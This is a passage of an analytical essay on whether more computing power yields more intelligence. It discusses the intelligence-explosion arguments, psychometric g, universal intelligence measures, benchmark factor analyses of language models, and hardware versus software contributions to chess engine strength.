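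A dog that looks at a chessboard and walks away would do the same thing, only sooner, if its mind ran a million times faster. This is a good argument against the strict claim that faster hardware alone produces more intelligence, at least for programs that go through a fixed series of steps.

But the dog is a convenient choice because, unlike a search program, it has no procedure for turning spare time into better chess moves. Kurzweil's simple chess program would play perfectly on a machine fast enough to follow every line to the end of the game. In this narrow case, more speed improves play with no new idea in the program. Walsh points out, however, that even exponential growth in computing cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still, and that no increase in speed makes an undecidable problem (one that no program can solve in every case) decidable.

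Learning is a harder case because dogs learn too. Most people would expect no human insight from Vinge's dog, even after a thousand years of experience. Presumably a dog's brain can store and combine only so much, so further experience eventually adds little. A learning machine with a fixed network could reach a similar limit. But its developers can use extra compute to enlarge the network and train it on more data, which is closer to giving the dog a bigger brain than to speeding up the one it has. Human brains are much larger than dogs' brains, and the thought experiment cannot show how much of the difference in intelligence comes from size and how much from design.

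Walsh accepts much of this. He says that faster computers let AI systems learn more quickly and from bigger data sets, and he quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that earlier neural networks set no records in recognising continuous speech because "they were not big enough". But he doubts that clock speed alone is enough, because human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he sees no clear reason to think that a faster clock could replace them. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its growth would run away. The thought experiment about the dog therefore leaves the method version open, because how far search and learning can go before they level off depends on the particular system.

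### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Chalmers makes a related distinction between two kinds of runaway progress. In a speed explosion, machines of human-level intelligence design faster processors and then run on them. Suppose that each doubling of speed takes two years of work, as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

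$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years, although physical limits would stop the process earlier. Chalmers assumes throughout that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence, so the designers at the end are no more intelligent than the ones at the start.

An intelligence explosion needs each generation of machines to be better at thinking. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better one, which can do the same again. According to Chalmers, the crucial assumption is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and suggests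 how it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Faster hardware would get the machines to that limit sooner without raising it.

Chalmers says the two explosions are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. They would also reinforce each other. He notes that emulated human brains on fast hardware might create a more intelligent AI much sooner than people could, even if the emulations were no cleverer than people. Unlike an accelerated dog, an accelerated engineer can do AI research, which may produce a better program. Speed therefore matters a great deal once a machine can improve programs, but anyone forecasting from hardware growth still has to explain where the first such machine comes from.

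Chalmers thought that software would hold up the first human-level AI. "We have to find the right algorithms," he wrote, and he thought that no one had come close, so he did not consider hardware trends a good guide to when it would arrive. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. He agreed with Allen and Greaves that better programs were important, but disagreed about how people would get them. He doubted that anyone would write the program directly and thought that a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it.

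He also expected learning to be an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Walsh objects that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. People can learn a new skill much more easily than they can improve their general ability to learn, and learning programs often stop improving at a task however much they are adjusted. When Walsh wrote, people made all the improvements to learning algorithms. Language models now do some of that programming, which weakens his objection, but he was right that getting better at a task does not automatically make a system better at learning.

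### The exchange after fifteen years

Allen and Greaves were right that faster machines would need new programs. Today's language models can write working code and answer questions on most subjects, and they rely on methods developed after 2011. Their network design, the transformer, dates from 2017, and developers also had to work out how to train very large networks and get them to follow instructions. Researchers had been using backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each connection in a network, since the 1980s. It achieved far more once they had faster processors and more data, but it still needed new programs around it.

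"The Singularity Isn't Near" was wrong that the new software would require a scientific account of human cognition. Developers built it without one, and neuroscience has not produced one since. The developers don't fully understand how their trained networks work either. The complexity brake may be a fair description of brain research, but it slows AI only to the extent that AI depends on understanding human cognition, and the learning methods of the past fifteen years have depended on it very little.

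Kurzweil was more accurate about learning than about neuroscience. Artificial neurons loosely resemble real ones, but language models did not come from the research he recommended, which was to scan the brain and work out what its modules do. The history also partly fits the inducement version, since cheap graphics processors encouraged researchers to try networks that had been too large to train. But those researchers also needed large collections of text and images, which mostly came from the growth of the internet, so the timing depended on more than the price of computing.

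Allen and Greaves's conclusion could still prove true, because 2045 is nineteen years away. A defender could say that present systems fall short of human intelligence and that closing the gap will take the theory of cognition Allen and Greaves called for. That may be right, but the defender would have to name the missing abilities and explain why learning cannot supply them. The defence also depends on how far the systems are from human intelligence, which is hard to judge on a single scale when a program can write good code but fail at a child's puzzle.

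## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

A forecast that machines will become more intelligent than people needs some way of comparing the two. If one system does at least as well as another on every test, and better on some, it is reasonable to call it more intelligent. The comparison is harder when each system is better at something. Suppose that two systems take three tests, each marked out of 100:

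| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 |
| Reading | 60 | 60 |
| Remembering last week's instructions | 30 | 80 |

With equal weights, A averages 60 and B about 63. If mathematics counts for half and the other two tests for a quarter each, A gets 67.5 and B gets 60, although neither system has changed. A third system that scored 95, 70 and 85 would beat both of them under any weights.

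The claim that compute produces intelligence is easiest to state when comparing a machine with its predecessors. If extra compute raises every test score, the newer machine is more intelligent however the scores are weighted. Comparing machines with people is harder, because machines passed us at arithmetic long ago and still do worse at other things. Until a machine matches people at everything, the date when it "overtakes" them depends on how the scores are weighted. Forecasters who treat intelligence as a single quantity also assume that the separate scores reflect one underlying ability, an assumption psychologists have argued about for more than a century.

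### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, was responsible. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers have since found the same positive correlations across many sets of tests and populations, and that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

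A common way to extract the factor has three steps:

1. Rescale the tests so that each has the same average and the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the set of weights (with their squares adding up to one) that makes people's weighted totals differ as much as possible.

The weighted total is called the first principal component, and it serves as the general factor. Its share of the variation is easy to work out if all K tests correlate equally with each other, at r:

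$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the general factor covers 46 per cent of the variation in scores, which is within the range found in people. Any two of these tests share only 16 per cent of their variation (the square of 0.4). A general factor can therefore cover about half the variation even when the tests correlate only moderately.

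General factors (g) from different sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and they predict educational attainment and job performance. But Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores, which is well established, from g as a cause, which is a theory about why the scores correlate.

Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival theory in 1916. Suppose that the mind has 100 small, independent processes and that each test uses 40 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 16 processes, which gives a correlation of 16/40, or 0.4. Ten such tests produce a general factor that accounts for 46 per cent of the variance, as before, although almost certainly no single process contributes to all ten. In another theory, abilities help each other to develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. We can't tell which theory is right from the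 size of the general factor, because all of them can produce the same correlations.

Even if g is a single cause of the differences among people, engineers may not be able to increase it without limit. An IQ score gives a person's position in a population, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 80 billion has an IQ of 200, and 80 billion is roughly ten times the number of people alive. The score indicates how rare such a person would be, but very little about what that person could do. The scale also has no true zero, so it cannot be used to say that one person is twice as intelligent as another.

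Factor analysis also misses abilities that hardly vary. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form lasting memories and recognise a face, so these abilities contribute little to the differences between people's scores. A machine may lack one of them completely. Similarly, a sports scientist could extract a factor of general fitness from people's results in running, lifting and swimming, but it would not help rank a motorcycle against a boat.

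### Reaction time and brain size

People with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster and to have slightly larger brains, which may seem to support forecasts based on hardware. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career studying g, thought it reflected processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. In a 2001 study of 900 Scottish adults in their fifties, Ian Deary and colleagues found that intelligence scores correlated at −0.31 with the time taken to press a button at a signal, and at −0.49 with the time taken to choose the right button out of four. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tended to take less time.

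Inspection time is a purer measure of speed because nobody has to respond quickly. A screen briefly shows two lines, and the experimenter finds the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably tell which is longer. Grudnik and Kranzler pooled studies of this task in 2001 and found an average correlation of about −0.3 with intelligence, or −0.5 after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of brain volume, covering more than 8,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence.

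These effects are real, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Squaring the correlations gives the share they explain, which is 24 per cent for the four-button task and only 6 per cent for brain volume. The correlations also do not show that making a brain faster would make it more intelligent, because quick reactions may partly result from good attention or good health. The relation does not hold across different designs. Computers have reacted faster than people since the 1940s, and an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as ours.

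Brain volume is also a poor stand-in for processor speed, because a larger brain is more like a larger network than a faster chip. At most, the correlation weakly supports the method version of the claim.

### Universal intelligence

A scale for machine intelligence should not depend on how people differ, but it does need a definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that calling one model "more intelligent" than another is misleading, partly because neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and educators have never agreed on a definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected dozens of definitions, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

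In their framework, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number. For example, an agent might have to guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receive a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all such environments into one score:

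$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
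- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's therefore gets 1/1,024 of the weight. These weights keep the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments. They are also why the formula yields a single number. A person had to decide how much mathematics should count when comparing systems A and B, but here the weights follow from the complexity of the environments.

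Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations to be part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, a fourth-degree polynomial, fits the same numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects simplicity as a basis for the weights.

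The formula places no limit on the agent's internal workings, so a program that reaches its decisions by enormous brute-force search scores as well as an efficient one that makes the same decisions. The score can never exceed 1, so intelligence has a ceiling on this scale, which is the most general that anyone has proposed. Hutter had earlier defined a theoretical agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score.

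Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, you have to know what every shorter program eventually produces, but some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test that approximates the score.

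The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

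*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on how the environments are weighted. Suppose one environment gives the maximum reward forever after one first action and nothing forever after the other. If that environment counts for 99.9 per cent of the total, an agent that happens to make the right first choice scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else each can do. The paper proves that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it close to the top of the scale. Some machines also put AIXI close to the bottom.

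Defenders of the measure can object that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Even if we require that programs translate easily to and from a familiar machine, someone has to choose that machine. The formula therefore still depends on human judgement, to choose the reference machine instead of the weights.

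Leike and Hutter also considered comparisons without weights. They proved that if every environment a computer can simulate is allowed, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. Whenever two agents act differently, there is an environment that rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does. One system can therefore be better than another at every task only if the tasks come from a limited list, which people have to choose.

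### Kelly's dimensions and Chollet's efficiency

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Kelly saw each kind of mind as a different mixture of abilities, not a step on a ladder from mouse to genius. He also argued that engineers can't make one design the best at everything, because improving one ability usually means giving up some of another.

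Kelly is right that the squirrel and the calculator have no natural order, but that doesn't rule out a machine smarter than people. A machine that matched us at every task we care about, and did much better at some, would be smarter in any ordinary sense, however many dimensions intelligence has. His point about trade-offs is strongest when resources are fixed. A computer with more memory and processing power can hold a chess program and a translation program at once without making either worse. More compute could therefore improve many abilities together even though they are not one quantity, which is enough for the method version.

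The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguished intelligence from skill, because developers can buy skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or by building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out most of the detail, his formula for each task has the form

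$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His main formula does not include compute, though he noted that one could also measure efficiency in computation, time or energy. If compute is included, a program that needs a thousand times as much of it to learn the same skill is less intelligent. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test for efficient learning while assuming very little prior knowledge.

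By Chollet's definition, much of the gain from extra compute is in skill. This is a serious objection to calling the result intelligence, but a less serious one to forecasts of what machines will be able to do, because an employer or a government may care about the skill and not about how many examples it took to learn. The definition still requires choosing tasks and weighting them, so it changes what the scale measures without solving the problem of systems A and B.

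### A common factor in language models

Researchers have applied factor analysis to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, as a mental test. In an early study of 29 models, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest of these, comprehension, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that one component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, and that three explained about 97 per cent.

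Most later studies also found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found it in a public ranking of models, along with some overlap between two tests of knowledge beyond that factor. The studies varied in size, with David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysing 591 models in 2024, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covering 156, and Krakauer having complete scores for 19.

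| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies | People | Various | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 models | 5 | 77% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the factor seems larger in models than in people. One reason is that the models were released years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that such models differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations, much as testing ten-year-olds together with adults would. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting from each test score the score that the model's release date would predict. The largest factor fell from 90 to 77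 per cent, so general progress over time explains only part of the factor.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers specialised. On four tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent in the following six months, and 64 per cent after that. But the last group contains only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

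He also found that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Most of this result is probably arithmetic. When five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, the five leftover scores for each model must add up to nearly zero, so a positive score on one test requires a negative score elsewhere. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

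Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar pattern in a different set of tests. The analysis found a large general component and a second one of borderline significance, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on the second component do well at tasks that require taking many actions, and less well at vision and mathematics.

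### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlations it found between benchmarks encouraged this approach. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

The index solves a practical problem. Old models have no scores on new benchmarks, and new models get nearly full marks on old ones, so averages would compare models on different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that

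$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big),$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model two units below it scores 12. A computer then adjusts all the values until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never met.

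The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI does this by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gap of 20 points therefore means the distance between those two models. The scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable, just as a day at 30 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 15 °C. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie the scale to anything outside them, but the result is harder to interpret.

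The index cannot show that capability is one quantity, because the method assumes that it is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not fully capture what models can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. A fairer test is how well the number predicts individual scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71 per cent of the variation on average, which is good but leaves room for specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

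### An uneven profile

Benchmarks mostly test what developers are trying to improve. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the abilities that psychologists test in people. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines the two views of human intelligence by putting g at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

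| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every row, so it is more capable under any weights. But its distance from a human adult, who would score 100, depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for storing new long-term memories, because neither could reliably retain what it learned in one conversation and use it days later. For retrieval, both got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas quickly from stored knowledge and none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. If memory storage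 counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 instead of 57.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage still earns 9 points for its speed, but he doubts that something unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired by amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

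The overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same results with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so strength in one area cannot make up for a zero in another. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 per cent on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but the geometric version is 1.9. An ordinary average is suitable when one ability can substitute for another, and a geometric mean when every ability is essential. Which is the better way to measure intelligence depends partly on the work the system has to do.

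Speed is only one row of this table. Both models got 3 points for speed, which they earned in reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Faster hardware could presumably raise that score, since GPT-5 lost points partly because it was slow with images and sound, but this would directly add at most 7 points to a total score out of 100.

### One ability or shared training

The common factor in language models could reflect one underlying ability, such as a general skill at finding patterns, that improves all the others as it grows. It could also come from how developers make the models. Most of them train similar networks on overlapping text from the internet, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at. A company with more money can pay for more compute, better data and more staff, which improve its models' mathematics, coding and knowledge together. In the same way, pupils at well-funded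 schools may do better in every subject, and a factor analysis of their marks would partly measure the schools' budgets.

Krakauer's correction for release dates doesn't separate these explanations, because models released in the same month can still differ in budget. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the number of adjustable values in a model explained only about 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. A better test would be to train several models with the same compute on very different data. If their mathematics, coding and reading scores still rose and fell together, that would be evidence for a shared ability, but if each model were good only at what its data covered, the factor would look more like a product of shared training.

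Whether the general factor reflects one underlying ability or shared training makes little difference to hardware-based forecasts of abilities that the benchmarks cover. Compute that improves many separate skills is almost as useful as compute that improves a single general one. The distinction matters a great deal for abilities that no benchmark in the analysis covers. If there is one underlying ability, they should improve as well, but if the factor comes from shared training, they may not improve at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on memory storage, so it added nothing to the differences between them, and a factor analysis of the two models could not have detected that this ability was missing.

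## Chess and other search problems: what faster machines bought

Chess is a single task with an agreed way of keeping score, so measuring progress at it doesn't require weighting different abilities. Programs have played chess since the 1950s, and the compute they use has grown about a hundred-millionfold, which gives us an unusually long record of how extra compute affects skill.

The Elo system turns the results of games into ratings. A player rated x points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the available points:

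$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 50 per cent, while a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects 76 per cent and one rated 400 points higher expects 91. Players who score more than expected gain rating points. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014.

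### How a program looks ahead

Like Kurzweil's simple program, most chess programs have searched to some depth and assumed that each side will choose its best move. Programmers call this the minimax rule. The programs score each position they evaluate, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A typical program counts a knight or bishop as 300 to 350, a rook as about 500 and a queen as 850 to 1,000, then adjusts the total for factors such as king safety.

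A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. If each position has 35, every further ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by 35, so looking four plies ahead means evaluating about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating about 1.8 billion.

Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply. It then examines move B and finds that the first reply wins one of its knights for nothing. It can reject B without checking the other replies, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. Pruning works best when the program examines the strongest moves first. In the best case, each further ply multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35.

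Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, looking twelve plies ahead would take more than 500 years if it followed every line, but only 11 seconds with the best possible pruning. A thirteenth ply would take about a minute.

Modern programs also search less deeply after moves that look unpromising. They sometimes miss a good move this way, but Regan reports that such shortcuts bring the multiplier below 2. A tenfold increase in speed adds about 1.3 plies when the multiplier is 6 and 3.3 plies when it is 2, so programs with better search gain more depth from a faster machine.

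### Sixty years of chess ratings

Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 study) built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs. In the late 1970s, he measured the value of looking ahead by making Belle play against itself at different search depths. The version that searched three plies scored four points out of twenty against the version that searched four, a gap of about 240 Elo points. Regan summarises the experiments as a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, but a follow-up found smaller gains beyond seven plies.

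Around 1990, two research groups disagreed about how much deeper search could improve chess programs. Hans Berliner and his colleagues concluded from similar experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The group that built Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, predicted that searching 14 or 15 plies would produce a rating of 3400. In Regan's view, Deep Blue's strength fell between the two predictions. Its designers expected a gain of 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed.

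Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997. IBM had doubled the machine's speed between the matches, which should have added about 60 rating points. The change in the score corresponds to about 180 points, but six-game matches are too short to measure such a difference. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had also helped improve the program. Regan, who estimates ratings from the quality of the moves, rates Kasparov's play in the rematch at only 2585, with a margin of error of 260.

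Thompson and colleagues examined chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 Elo points, which means that the stronger program should score about 80 per cent against the weaker one. Differences in compute accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers attribute the rest to other factors, including algorithmic progress that did not depend on compute.

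The 88 per cent doesn't measure how much hardware contributed, because ratings and compute both rose for six decades, and anything else that rose steadily over that time would also correlate with ratings. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in compute with changes in rating. The gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation. They point out that this is a demanding test, because programmers need time to take advantage of new hardware. They also argue that engineers' own experiments show that compute improves performance, and that nobody would have spent so much on it otherwise. These are convincing reasons to think that compute helps, but they don't establish how much the old programs would have improved on the new machines.

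A single chess program gains less from each doubling of compute as the total grows. Michael Hippke, who has run many experiments with chess engines (the programs that choose the moves), gives rough figures in a reply to Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. A doubling adds about 300 rating points at very low compute, about 70 in the range where engines usually run, and only 30 after about ten doublings. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* likewise found that two modern engines almost stopped improving at the top of the range. The historical average of 73 points per doubling comes from a series of different programs. As one program's gains shrank, programmers replaced it with another that could make better use of the next machine.

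Part of the flattening may come from chess itself. Regan points out that if an engine can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, even a perfect player's rating can exceed the engine's by only a limited amount. For example, an engine that draws one game in ten and loses the rest scores 5 per cent, so no opponent could be rated more than about 510 points higher. A program whose rating is already close to that of a perfect player can gain little from more compute.

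### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, investigated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He ran 10,000 matches between the 2016 engine Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and some older engines. By his estimate, Stockfish's rating fell below 2850 at 68 MIPS. The 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale for desktop computers in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. Moravec had rated Deep Blue as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, so on these figures Stockfish needs roughly one forty-thousandth of that computing power.

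This result is partly an extrapolation, because Hippke did not run the program on a 486. He limited the number of positions it could examine on a modern computer, then used old benchmark results to work out which processor could have examined that many in the same time. He also left the memory at its modern size, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. He thought his estimates of compute were probably within 20 per cent and certainly within 50. He repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and got different numbers but the same general picture. The exact year is uncertain, but only a very large error would mean that Stockfish needed a supercomputer.

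Other comparisons point the same way. Regan cites a contest in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster. Zhukov (2025), in the forum discussion *The future of computer chess*, posted the result of a match in which the 2005 engine Fruit 2.1 lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having a thousand times as much thinking time. This is weaker evidence, since the post gives few details. EvilNalu (2025), in *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess*, estimates that a recent Stockfish would surpass the best human players at around 100 positions a second, a two-millionth of Deep Blue's speed. However, the recent version does more work on each position, and its neural network would not fit in the memory of a computer that slow.

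### Dividing the credit

Hippke's result seems to contradict the finding that compute accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. Both can be true because hardware and programs improved together, and each made the other more valuable. A calculation with the multipliers for pruning illustrates this. Suppose that an old program multiplies its work by 6 for each ply and a new one by 2, and that an old machine examines a million positions per move and a new one a billion. The search depths are:

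| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 7.7 plies | 19.9 plies |
| New machine | 11.6 plies | 29.9 plies |

Replacing both the machine and the program adds 22.2 plies. Replacing the machine first adds 3.9 plies, and replacing the program then adds 18.3. In the other order, the program adds 12.2 and the machine adds 10. Hardware therefore accounts for 17 or 45 per cent of the gain, depending on the order. About six of the plies appear only when the new program runs on the new machine, and there is no correct way to assign them to either. The new program's plies are worth less than the old one's because it searches many lines less thoroughly, but the same problem arises if we measure the gain in Elo points.

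Thompson and colleagues compare old programs on old machines with new programs on new machines. They acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use that compute. Hippke's experiment runs different programs on the same machine. Neither result shows how much of the progress came from hardware alone.

Hippke tried to measure that share in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one, but good desktop processors had become only 8 times faster at running the program. With 8 times the compute, the old version gained 189 rating points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, which exaggerate differences. Hippke concluded that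 hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and software the rest. He tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and only eight years of progress. An older engine, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 of its games, so he couldn't tell how much weaker it was.

Christiano points out that the answer also depends on the level of play. Programmers design new engines for machines that can search deeply, but they may not have designed old engines to work at that depth. Comparing the two at a modern level of play therefore makes software progress look larger than comparing them at a 1990s level.

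Even when the date of an improvement is known, it can be hard to tell whether hardware or software caused it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds steady progress in a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal gains. The list's organisers had switched to faster computers just as a much better engine, Rybka 3, arrived. Other lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump, so both changes probably contributed.

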